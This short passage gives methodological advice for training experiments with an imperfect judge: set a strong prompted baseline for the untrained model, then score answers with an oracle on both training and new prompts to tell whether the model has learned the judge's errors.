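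Before measuring any gain, the experimenter should also give the untrained model the ordinary prompt that works best for it and extract its answers reliably. Finally, they should use the oracle to score the model's answers to the training prompts as well as to new ones. If a model trained on a wrong judge gets worse on the training prompts while improving on new ones, it has probably learned the judge's errors along with a useful habit.
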